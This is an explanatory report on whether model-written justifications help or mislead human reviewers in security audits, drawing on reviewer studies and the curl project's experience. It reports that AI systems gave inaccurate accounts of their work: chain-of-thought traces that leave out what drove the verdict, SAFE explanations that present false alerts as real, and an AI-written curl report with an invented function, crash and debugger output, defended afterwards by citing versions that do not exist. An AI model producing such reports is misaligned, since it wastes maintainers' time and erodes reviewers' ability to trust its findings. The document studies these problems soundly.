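# Do model-written justifications help or mislead human reviewers in security audits?

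## What a reviewer decides, and how a written justification can change the decision

A security audit examines software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to crash a program, read private data or take over a machine. Auditors read the source code, run automated tools over it and try to break the running program. They write up each suspected flaw as a finding, a claim that a particular piece of code contains a vulnerability. A human reviewer then decides whether the finding is real and how urgent it is, and accepts it, rejects it or queues it for repair. Security teams call this step triage.

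Large language models now do much of the work of examining code. They report vulnerabilities, declare code safe and propose patches, usually with a written justification. The justification could help a reviewer tell right verdicts from wrong ones, or it could just make the reviewer more likely to agree. No published randomized trial seems to have measured how many errors professional auditors catch with and without model-written justifications. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related areas such as ordinary code review, question answering, medicine and aviation, and how far it applies to security audits must be judged case by case.

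### How a finding travels

Security audits used written justifications before AI. In *How to write an application security finding*, the software-security foundation OWASP asks for a description, a location, a severity rating and a recommended fix. It also asks the author to justify the rating by how easily an attacker could discover and use the flaw and how much damage would follow. False alarms also predate AI. In *Practice #12*, UC Davis tells its developers that static analysis tools, which scan source code without running it, may flag many false positives (reported vulnerabilities that are not vulnerabilities). A person who knows the context still has to judge severity.

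The volume of findings to review has grown. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, publishes running counts from its search for flaws in open-source software. In the year to November 2, 2026, its models produced 37,966 candidates. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and, if it is real, write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. Another 3,225 findings had gone straight to maintainers without that check. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws. Anthropic says human triage limits the rate of the process. With about six candidates for every one the firms have reviewed, anything that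 speeds up review is attractive, even a justification that sounds right but may not be.

Checking a single finding can take several people's time. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent twenty minutes on the browser's JavaScript engine and reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. One researcher confirmed the bug on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team filed it with a description and a proposed patch. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

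### What a model may attach, and what a mistake costs

The most familiar kind of justification is an argument that a bug is real. It might trace how a number supplied by an attacker reaches a memory copy without a length check. A reviewer who wrongly accepts it passes on a false positive, and someone loses hours trying to reproduce the bug or writes an unnecessary patch, which may introduce a new bug. The mistake tends to be discovered because the next person has to work on the finding.

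A reviewer who wrongly accepts an argument that code is safe misses a vulnerability, and nothing prompts anyone to look again until a later audit or an attacker finds it. Human developers already write such arguments. In *Document Your Responses to False Positives*, Salesforce asks people who submit software to its security review to give the location of each issue a scanner flags and explain why the code is not vulnerable.

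A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that some models produce before they answer. Readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Suppose the trace describes following a value through six functions, but the model actually reached its verdict because of a suggestive function name. Even if the verdict is right, the reviewer has learned something false about how the model works and will trust its later findings more than they deserve.

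A critique points out errors in a piece of work, and that work may itself be a finding. In one bug-hunting effort Anthropic had Claude critique, de-duplicate and re-rank its own crashes before human researchers validated the vulnerabilities. A wrong critique at that stage can discard a real vulnerability before any person sees it, whereas a wrong critique of sound code adds a false positive. (Critiques also figure in proposals for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided.)

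A proof of concept is an input or program that triggers the claimed vulnerability when someone runs it. A fake one usually fails when the reviewer tries it, so reviewers are more likely to err by reading too much into one that works. Ben Asher's team, at Mozilla's encouragement, submitted crashing test cases in bulk without being sure that all of them mattered for security, and some did not. The two exploits that Claude managed to write worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines such attacks. A reviewer who takes a crash as proof of high severity may prioritize the wrong repair.

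According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the Firefox team singled out minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches as key to trusting the submissions. A maintainer can run or test all of these, and the team did not list prose arguments. This is one team's testimony, not a measurement, and it was relayed by the company that sent the reports, but it fits the experimental evidence below fairly well.

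### Ways to go wrong

Long before language models, psychologists studying cockpits and control rooms had named the kinds of mistakes a reviewer can make. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two resulting errors. In a commission error, a person acts on the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it.

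Commission and omission errors both occur easily in an audit. Accepting a false finding or a wrong assurance that code is safe is a commission error. If a model lists three of the four flaws in a file, and the reviewer reads the list instead of the file, missing the fourth is an omission error. A thorough-looking justification of the three might make this error more likely, since it gives the impression that someone has checked the whole file.

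Research on AI advice mostly uses the terms overreliance and underreliance instead. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong AI verdict and underreliance as failing to accept a right one. Underreliance gets less attention, but in triage it means that a reviewer dismisses a real vulnerability.

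### Does it matter whether the text is true to the model?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification reports what produced the verdict. It is separate from whether the verdict is correct and whether the argument is good. A model's internal workings are hard to read, so researchers look for signs of faithfulness in its behaviour. They may put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model changes its answer and builds its reasoning around the hint. They may also ask two logically contradictory questions and check whether the model gives both the same answer with different reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that thinking models, which write long traces before they respond, do better on such tests but are still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful while leaving key factors out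 of their reasoning, an omission that a reader of the trace cannot notice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that unfaithful justifications can still be useful, because faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a decision on a single case and what counts is whether the text lets the person verify the answer. A proof of concept supports this view. If it triggers the overflow, the overflow exists, however the model found it. Fok and Weld limit the claim to individual decisions and grant that a faithful account may help people debug a model or predict how well it will generalize. An organisation deciding whether to check a model's next thousand findings more lightly has to make that kind of prediction, and an unfaithful trace is a hazard there.

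### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to say yes

A reviewer's decisions depend on two things that are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the reviewer separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Readiness to accept is how often the reviewer accepts a verdict, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed around tasks such as spotting blips on a radar screen, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to analyse how people catch errors in AI output.

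The theory pictures every finding as making an impression of some strength on the reviewer. Real findings tend to make stronger impressions than false ones, but the two sets overlap, like two bell curves with different centres. The reviewer accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the centres:

d′ = z(share of right verdicts accepted) − z(share of wrong verdicts accepted)

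Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The threshold's position, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the reviewer is inclined to accept.

In a hypothetical case, a model reports 100 findings, of which 40 are real. A reviewer judges them three times, each time with no memory of the earlier rounds: first unaided, then with a merely persuasive justification for each finding, and then with an informative one.

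| | Real findings accepted (of 40) | False findings accepted (of 60) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 28 | 18 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Persuasive text | 36 | 35 | 61% | 1.07 | −0.75 |
| Informative text | 34 | 9 | 85% | 2.07 | 0 |

Unaided, the reviewer accepts 70% of the real findings and 30% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 (0.524 + 0.524). With the persuasive text, the reviewer accepts eight more real vulnerabilities but also 17 more false ones, so the text looks helpful only if the false ones aren't counted. The reviewer's ability to tell real findings from false ones barely changes, and the extra acceptances come from a lower threshold. The informative text roughly doubles d′.

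The percentage of correct decisions would not have revealed this reliably, because it depends on how many findings are real. Suppose that 94 of the 100 were real, close to the share that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, and that the reviewer accepted real and false findings at the same rates as in the table. The reviewer would still be right 70% of the time unaided, but 87% with the persuasive text and 85% with the informative one. Accepting every finding unread would be right 94% of the time. When a model is usually right, a text that only makes reviewers agree more often will therefore look helpful by this measure, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

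Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report an experimental result similar to the persuasive row. They had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got a bare recommendation, some got a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, and some got no AI help. The advice was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold for saying a theme was present fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation added. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and being readier to say a theme is present is a little different from being readier to agree with the machine. The closest equivalent in an audit would be a reviewer who needs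 less evidence before calling something a bug.

People can also lean towards rejecting the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting these rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.43, which is poor, and a threshold well on the sceptical side. Four of the datasets also had conditions with explanations, which showed no clear overall pattern in discrimination or readiness to accept. Most of those explanations were highlighted words, heatmaps or examples, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of a well-argued paragraph.

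### The cost of checking

The best available explanation of how a justification could help reviewers tell correct verdicts from wrong ones is that it makes verdicts easier to check. A reviewer given a verdict can redo the task, check the verdict with the help of the justification, or simply accept it, which takes no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh these options, though not always consciously, and choose to overrely when checking takes too much effort for what it gains them. On this account, a justification changes nothing if following it takes about as much work as solving the problem. If it makes checking much easier than starting again, people check and catch more errors. The group's experiments, which used mazes, mostly support this account.

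Testing a verdict takes an auditor time and skill. Verifying three pages of fluent prose about how memory might become corrupted can take more of both than reading the function itself, whereas checking a forty-byte input that crashes the program takes a minute.

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. Deciding whether the points of a large network can be coloured with three colours, so that no two connected points match, may take an exhaustive search, but checking a proposed colouring takes only one pass over the connections. They sorted 29 combinations of study and task from earlier research. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three the team did as well when it saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld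 did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so it illustrates their theory more than it tests it. Still, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible finding that users relied less on a model's wrong answers when they could see sources alongside them.

A model can support a claim that a bug exists with a proof of concept, which the reviewer can run. It generally cannot offer comparable evidence that code is safe, short of a formal mathematical proof, because one input that fails to crash the program leaves all the others untested. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a bad path does not show that no good path exists. A model therefore mostly has only prose to support a verdict that code is safe, which is the most dangerous verdict to accept wrongly.

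### Why agreement, trust and speed are poor evidence

Companies that sell or deploy these tools can easily count how often reviewers agree with them. In the invented case, the reviewer accepted 46 findings unaided, 71 with the persuasive text and 43 with the informative text, so agreement was lowest with the text that helped most. Even Anthropic's 94.2% is a rate at which human reviewers accepted findings. The firms reproduce each issue, which makes their acceptance much better evidence than simple agreement, but Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have wrongly accepted or rejected some findings.

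Ratings of trust are also a poor guide to whether explanations help people decide correctly. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. People trusted and preferred the AI when it listed the ingredients it had recognized, but they were better at noticing its errors when it showed them similar meals. Confidence can mislead in the same way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the mean confidence of people who answered wrongly rose from 3.46 at baseline to 3.90 with the fullest model-written narrative. However, confidence tracked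 accuracy somewhat better with that narrative than at baseline, where higher confidence had gone with lower accuracy. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and came to a similar view, that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate.

Faster review is useful if everything else stays equal, but review time alone can't show whether it does. Benk and Miller's fastest group, which saw only the recommendation, averaged 28.9 seconds per decision, while the slowest, which explored the evidence without a recommendation, averaged 48.5. Their accuracy was about the same, but only the fast group had lowered its threshold. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with a language model's help, and the time they took had almost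 no correlation with whether they were right (r = 0.099). A quick reviewer may have found an efficient way to check, or may have stopped checking. To tell which, researchers have to plant wrong verdicts among the right ones and compare reviewers who see the justification with reviewers who see only the verdict.

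## Explanations attached to vulnerability alerts and security patches

Few studies of security tools include both wrong alerts and a comparison group that works without explanations. Some include wrong alerts but no such group, and others ask only whether people like the explanations. These studies are still informative, partly because in several of them a model wrote a convincing account of a vulnerability that did not exist.

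Static analysers tend to attach the same stock message to every alert from a given rule, and developers who cannot tell why the analyser flagged a line often dismiss the alert. The tools respond to this old complaint by using a language model to write about the particular line. In most designs, though, the model takes the alert as given and explains it.

### Explaining an alert that may be false

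*Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, SAFE, a plugin for the programming environment IntelliJ IDEA. SAFE gives OpenAI's GPT-4o an analyser's alert, the surrounding code and the path that untrusted data follows through the program, and has it explain the cause, consequences and remedy of the detected vulnerability. The prompt does not ask GPT-4o to check whether the vulnerability is real.

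Four security trainers rated the explanations on five-point scales. They rated every explanation at least "good" for being free of invented detail, and 90% "good" or "very good" for accuracy, which meant capturing the original warning and the meaning of the code. An explanation that carefully elaborated a false warning could therefore score well. When the researchers first looked through the output, they noticed that even for false positives, the explanations implied that the code was vulnerable. The trainers did not have to decide which alerts were real, so their ratings don't show whether the explanations would have misled them.

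The model's record as a detector may help explain the problem. The team had 22 models classify test cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of more than 2,000 small Java programs. GPT-4o caught nearly all the vulnerable ones, but 41% of the cases it flagged were harmless. A model that flags vulnerabilities so readily is unlikely to reject an analyser's alert. GPT-5 did better, with 22% of its flags wrong, so the tendency may be weaker in newer models. The researchers also suggest having the model validate each alert before explaining it.

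In their preliminary follow-up study, *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) did have people decide whether reported vulnerabilities were real. Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots of alerts, some of them false. Each person judged five alerts with a prototype that showed GPT-4's explanations and five with Qodana, an ordinary static-analysis plugin. People who started with the prototype classified 52% of alerts correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. People who started with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy was 41% with the model's explanations and 40% without them. Thirteen of the 20 nevertheless preferred the prototype, and they rated its explanations clearer, at 4.45 against 3.45 on a six-point scale.

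This small survey seems to be the closest thing in security to a test of accuracy with and without model-written explanations, but it is not a close match. The participants were not security auditors and could not explore the code, and Qodana shows its own messages. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Participants preferred explanations that had no visible effect on their accuracy.

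In redesigning SAFE, the team tried to tie each explanation to the project's code. Before writing, the model must look up the rule that raised the alert, then read the flagged lines and both ends of the data path. It can search the project, but it cannot change code or overrule the analyser. The developer sees a one-sentence summary, short sections on what is wrong and how to fix it, and a list of steps that link to the relevant lines. If explanations help by making verdicts easier to check, this change is sensible, because a reader who needs to check where untrusted input enters can follow a link to that code.

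But the template also calls for the impact on the application and an attack scenario, and it has no section for flagging a possible false positive. A false positive would get the same kind of write-up as a real vulnerability, and that write-up would include the developer's own variable names.

Johnson and colleagues compared the old and new versions with 24 people, including ten software developers and one security engineer. Fourteen had never used a static analyser. Each person used each version for fifteen minutes, on a different set of five alerts. Half of the ten alerts were false. Participants classified each alert as real, false or unsure, and proposed a fix.

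Accuracy was 46% with the old version and 53% with the new one, counting "unsure" as a mistake. Calling every alert real would have scored about 50%. Excluding the unsure answers raises the figures to 56% and 63%, which is still poor. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 possible decisions. Treating those decisions as independent gives a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points on the difference, so the redesign could have lowered accuracy by as much as 11 points or raised it by as much as 25. The researchers call the result uninformative, which seems right. Both versions supplied explanations, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether having an explanation is better than having none.

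The proposed fixes improved more. Two coders, who did not know which version a participant had used, rated 19% of the fixes correct with the old version and 41% with the new one. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), and it covers only real vulnerabilities, since a false positive needs no fix. An explanation could therefore help people fix real vulnerabilities without helping them recognize false positives.

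Trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, several participants said that the links raised their confidence, but two said that the annotations made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people based their trust on their own reading of the code. A security team would want reviewers to use explanations this way, but these participants misjudged a large share of the alerts.

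### Alerts on working code

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) watched 17 professional developers at Microsoft run an AI scanner, DeepVulGuard, on projects they were working on or knew well. A small specialised model flags suspicious code, then GPT-4 reviews the flagged snippet, confirms or rejects the flag, and explains its decision. Developers see only confirmed flags, so every alert comes with an argument in its favour.

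On a benchmark, 80% of the scanner's alerts were right, but when developers commented on 51 alerts from their own projects, they considered only 18% useful. In another 51%, the scanner had missed some context. For example, it treated a web address as something an attacker could control when the address came from an internal database. In the remaining 31%, it had misread a harmless pattern, such as a constant string that it took for a password.

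Many of the alerts were wrong, and the developers rejected most of those despite the explanations. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who worries that fluent text will persuade reviewers to accept wrong alerts. However, the developers knew the code better than an outside auditor usually does. Someone who knows where the web address comes from can refute the alert in seconds, whereas a newcomer would have to trace it through other files. More than half of the participants also had expertise in developing static-analysis tools.

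The study relied on the developers' own judgement of which alerts were useful and had no independent record of which were correct, so it can't show how many false alerts they believed or how many real ones they dismissed. One developer agreed that a warning about a file of secret keys described a real vulnerability, but set it aside because an attacker with access to the file system would already have the passwords. This may have been sound prioritisation or underreliance.

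The study also had no group without explanations. Of the developers' comments about the explanations, 35% were positive and 42% were complaints about length. "I usually read one or two lines and then I stopped there", one developer said. The parts of an explanation that nobody reads are unlikely to mislead reviewers, but they won't help them check anything either. Other developers noticed that the tool contradicted itself, such as when an explanation warned against a function called btoa and the proposed fix used it. The tool's track record seems to have mattered more to developers than how its explanations were written. Only 53% said they trusted the alerts, and 30% reported losing trust after repeated false positives.

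*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) reports better headline results but provides less evidence about explanations. In the study, 12 professional developers triaged alerts from a plain analyser and from AdaTaint, a system built on top of one. With AdaTaint, average time per alert fell by 31%, from 42.3 to 29.1 seconds, and trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5.

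AdaTaint uses a language model to identify which functions bring untrusted data into a program and which do something dangerous with it, then filters out alerts that look false. Lin doesn't mention showing developers any written explanations, and lists justifying suppressed alerts as an unsolved problem. The gains in speed and trust therefore most likely come from developers seeing fewer false alerts. On benchmarks, 62% of the plain analyser's alerts were correct, compared with 84% of AdaTaint's, so some of the extra trust was deserved. But Lin doesn't report how many of the alerts shown to developers were false or how often developers judged them correctly, so we can't tell whether the faster decisions were also good.

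### How often the explanations are true

Reviewers can better decide how closely to read a justification if they know how often such texts contain mistakes. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 420 of these texts in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They selected 30 C or C++ functions, three from each of ten vulnerability classes. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which the team ran on its own server, described each function from seven angles, including its data flow, memory use and outside resources. Two reviewers then rated every text.

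| Rating (of 210 texts per model) | GPT-5.4, first reviewer | GPT-5.4, second reviewer | DeepSeek, first reviewer | DeepSeek, second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 205 | 209 | 122 | 138 |
| Partly correct | 5 | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| Incorrect or invented | 0 | 0 | 44 | 15 |

A "partly correct" text got the main point right but contained at least one material error or unsupported claim. By that standard, the stronger model made almost no mistakes, while more than a third of the smaller model's texts had something wrong. The difference matters because a team that isn't allowed to send confidential code to an outside company might well choose a model it can run itself.

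After reconsidering their disagreements with the help of written guidelines, the reviewers still differed on 71 of the 420 texts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The counts for GPT-5.4 allow at most six disagreements, so the reviewers must have differed on at least 65 of the DeepSeek texts, or nearly a third. Their whole task was to check each text against a single function. An auditor with a queue of findings will have less time for each and may not notice that a paragraph is doubtful.

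GPT-5.4 earned its near-perfect score under instructions to describe behaviour without calling the code safe, vulnerable or exploitable. The score may not carry over to a model that must defend an alert, which is a different task, as SAFE's accounts of false positives show.

A reviewer could verify every sentence of a model's justification and still accept a wrong verdict, because a model may describe code correctly and misjudge whether it is vulnerable. When Trad and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of 526 functions were vulnerable, it classified 68.3% of them correctly but missed more than half of the vulnerable ones. Its accuracy fell to 65.4% when it first read its own descriptions of the functions. In one case, from the machine emulator QEMU, it judged a function to be free of vulnerabilities even though it had written in its description that no visible check kept an array index within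 bounds, which was the vulnerability.

The descriptions did contain useful information. A separate classifier that the team trained on code alone was right 67.9% of the time, and one trained on both code and GPT-5.4's descriptions was right 75.5% of the time. DeepSeek's descriptions worked almost as well, at 74.9%, even though they were full of errors. A classifier trained on a thousand labelled examples can learn which parts of a text to rely on. The team did not test whether human readers can do the same.

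### Choosing between two patches

A patch is also a kind of verdict, since whoever proposes one implies that it removes the vulnerability without breaking the rest of the program. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose between patches and what happens when they learn, or think they learn, who wrote them.

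The researchers recruited 111 master's students from software-security courses and 14 professionals from three companies. Four of the professionals were accredited evaluators at a French cybersecurity audit firm, so they are among the closest matches to the auditors this report is about. The researchers excluded people who had not agreed to research use of their answers or who failed attention checks, which left 93 participants (79 students and all 14 professionals).

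Each participant worked through four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java software. One let a crafted archive write files outside the intended folder, two let a malformed image trap a program in an endless loop, and one let an XML document pull in the contents of sensitive files. For each vulnerability, participants saw two patches side by side, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not yet know that models had written the patches. They rated how well they understood each patch and whether it would work, chose one, and explained why.

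On the next page, the questionnaire falsely labeled one patch as written by a person and the other as written by a language model. In two rounds the "person" label was on the patch the participant had chosen, and in the other two it was on the rejected patch. Participants could then change their choice.

Before the false statement, four judgements predicted which patch people chose. Each extra point by which people rated one patch above the other multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.6 for confidence that it preserved the program's existing behaviour, about 2.5 for understanding how it removed the vulnerability, 2.1 for belief that it did remove the vulnerability, and 1.9 for belief that it could be applied without further changes. Understanding a fix therefore influenced the choice separately from believing that it worked. The professionals gave too few answers for the same analysis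 to be informative.

The patches came without a separate justification, but each contained between four and eleven comments by the model that wrote it. When participants explained their choices in their own words, 45% of the answers mentioned security, 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand, and only 8% mentioned better comments. But when the researchers later asked directly, 82% of participants said that comments had influenced them. People may underreport the influence of explanatory text until asked about it, or the question may have suggested the answer.

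The professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their answers, compared with 49% for the students, and talked more about readability and good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct, because the questionnaire had said that every patch compiled and passed the relevant tests. That assumption did no harm in this experiment, because the researchers had also checked all eight patches by hand and were satisfied that they worked.

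Because the set contained no wrong patches, nobody could make a serious mistake, so the study measures preference rather than error detection. The researchers recommend that repair tools add comments on how a patch prevents the vulnerability, or a separate detailed explanation, which they say makes correctness easier to assess. Their results show that people like patches they understand, but it is still unknown whether a good explanation would also persuade them to accept a bad one. The researchers propose testing this with patches that look plausible but are deliberately wrong.

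The false statement about authorship had a clear effect on the students.

| Participants who switched to the other patch | Chosen patch credited to a person | Chosen patch credited to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 choices (6.3%) | 30 of 158 choices (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 choices (7.1%) | 2 of 28 choices (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 12 of 186 choices (6.5%) | 32 of 186 choices (17.2%) |

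About 6% switched away from a patch credited to a person, which gives an idea of how often people change their minds simply because they get a second look. Beyond that, a false label changed about one in eight student choices. The professionals seem unaffected by the label, but four switches in total are far too few to establish that.

Only 27% of participants' explanations for their final choice commented on the label. In 36 answers, participants said the label made no difference, and none of them switched in that round. Others admitted a bias, including one who accepted the human expert's patch because it was unclear how the model had been prompted. Participants who commented on the label switched 19% of the time, compared with 9% for those who did not.

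### A label that attracts

Labels can also make people accept a patch more readily. Papotti and colleagues tested this with students, using patches from an older kind of automated repair tool. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) set out the design in advance. Unlike the patches in the later experiment, some of these were wrong, even though all passed the projects' tests. Passing tests is weak assurance for a security fix. Of ten test-passing patches from SeqTrans, the security-specific tool in the experiment, only four were correct, three removed the vulnerability but broke something else, and three did not remove it.

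Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) asked students to review patches for seven vulnerabilities and mark each patch correct, partly correct or wrong. The researchers first told the students only that the patches came from general repair tools. They then told one group truthfully which tool specialised in security, misinformed the other group about this, and let everyone revise their answers. More students switched to the patches with the security label, whether or not those patches were correct. There was too little evidence to show whether a false label had a different effect from a true one.

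So the label "language model" made students less likely to accept sound patches, and the label "security tool" made them more likely to accept patches regardless of quality. A reviewer with little time has reason to favour a tool whose patches are better on average. But every patch from that tool carries the same label, so the label can change how readily a reviewer accepts the tool's patches without helping the reviewer find the bad ones.

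Reviewers can similarly trust a written justification because of the system behind it. Six people filled in a survey about SAFE at a workshop where practitioners tried the plugin. The most experienced of them gave it the lowest score for usefulness and the highest for trust, explaining that one trusts the underlying expert system.

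## The curl project's flood of AI-written vulnerability reports

curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and a great many online services contain copies of it, perhaps thirty billion in all by the estimate of its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. From 2019 the project paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that runs such "bug bounties". When Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop at the end of January 2026, the scheme had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

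The people who review curl's vulnerability reports know the code well, as did the Microsoft developers who rejected most of their scanner's false alerts. Those developers could stop reading after two lines, but curl's security team has to treat each report as possibly real until someone has looked into it. Since late 2023, language models have written more and more of these reports.

### A report in which nothing was real

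On May 4, 2025, HackerOne published *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), a report to curl from a user called evilginx. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and it carries several streams of data over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could declare that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, and curl would corrupt its own memory trying to handle the loop. An attacker might then crash curl or run code on the victim's machine.

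The report seemed to contain all the evidence a maintainer would need. It included a patch to turn aioquic, a Python library, into a malicious server, along with code for the server, a script to launch the attack, and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. It also showed a session in gdb, a debugger, with curl crashing in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. In that session, a processor register held 0x4141414141414141, the hexadecimal form of eight capital A's. The attack code sends long runs of that letter, so a reader who knows memory corruption would conclude that the attacker's data had overwritten curl's own.

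In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) analyzes an unnamed example that matches this report. He concludes that "Nothing in this report is real", since the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents are invented.

A maintainer can expose such a report with two simple checks, neither of which requires following the argument about streams. One is to search the source code for the function, which takes seconds, and the other is to try to apply the patch. According to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports* (2025), the material failed to apply to current versions of the software.

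Maintainers may have to keep investigating a report after it fails a check. Harry Sintonen explains in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone* that when a maintainer objects, the sender refers to some older or newer version of the software and cites identifiers for versions that don't exist, which the maintainer then has to check. Sintonen thinks the report looks convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert, and that finding the discrepancies takes an expert's time. He also infers from the public history of the sender's account that some organisations paid for reports like this one because a bounty costs less than a proper analysis. If he is right, some reviewers believed invented evidence, or at least stopped checking because of it, but he gives no details of how they decided.

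Stenberg has described an earlier case hour by hour. On the morning of December 28, 2023, he received a tidy report of a buffer overflow in curl's code for the WebSocket protocol, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The report came from a user with a decent reputation and included a proposed fix. Nineteen minutes later, having read the code three times without finding the overflow, he asked where it was. The user replied with a series of hallucinated answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He never believed the false report, but because it was better written, it took him longer to reject than a crude one, which he could have dismissed at once.

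By mid-2025 these reports were taking up a serious amount of the security team's time. In *Death by a thousand slops* ("slop" is the usual word for worthless AI output), Stenberg (2025) says that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight such reports had arrived in the previous week.

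The team responded partly by learning to recognize slop. In May 2025 Stenberg began banning anyone who sent it, and remarked that curl had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. His February 2026 slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, list the signs, including perfect English, excessive politeness, too many bullet points and great length. They also list the danger that the flood would make the team reject real reports. Within months the signs had stopped being useful. By October 2026, Stenberg wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports from the last few months had involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate. Dismissing machine-sounding reports would have worked well in May 2025, but a year later it would have led the team to reject many accurate ones.

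### From invented bugs to real ones

Stenberg has published figures at intervals, with somewhat different categories each time. The first two periods below overlap.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) | – | – |
| Start of bounty to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | – |
| 2025 | about two a week by July | under 5% | – | about 20% by July |
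| 2026, before November | more than one a day by May | over 11% | about 43% | practically none since spring |
| One Anthropic scan, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | – |

The slop column is the least reliable. In his February 2026 slides, Stenberg put slop at "30-70% of submissions", far above his July 2025 estimate, and added that the exact rate was hard to assess. People also write bad reports without AI, and some who use AI hide it. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is more reliable because the team decides on each report.

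That share fell by about two thirds in 2025 and has since recovered a good deal, while the number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that reports in May were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

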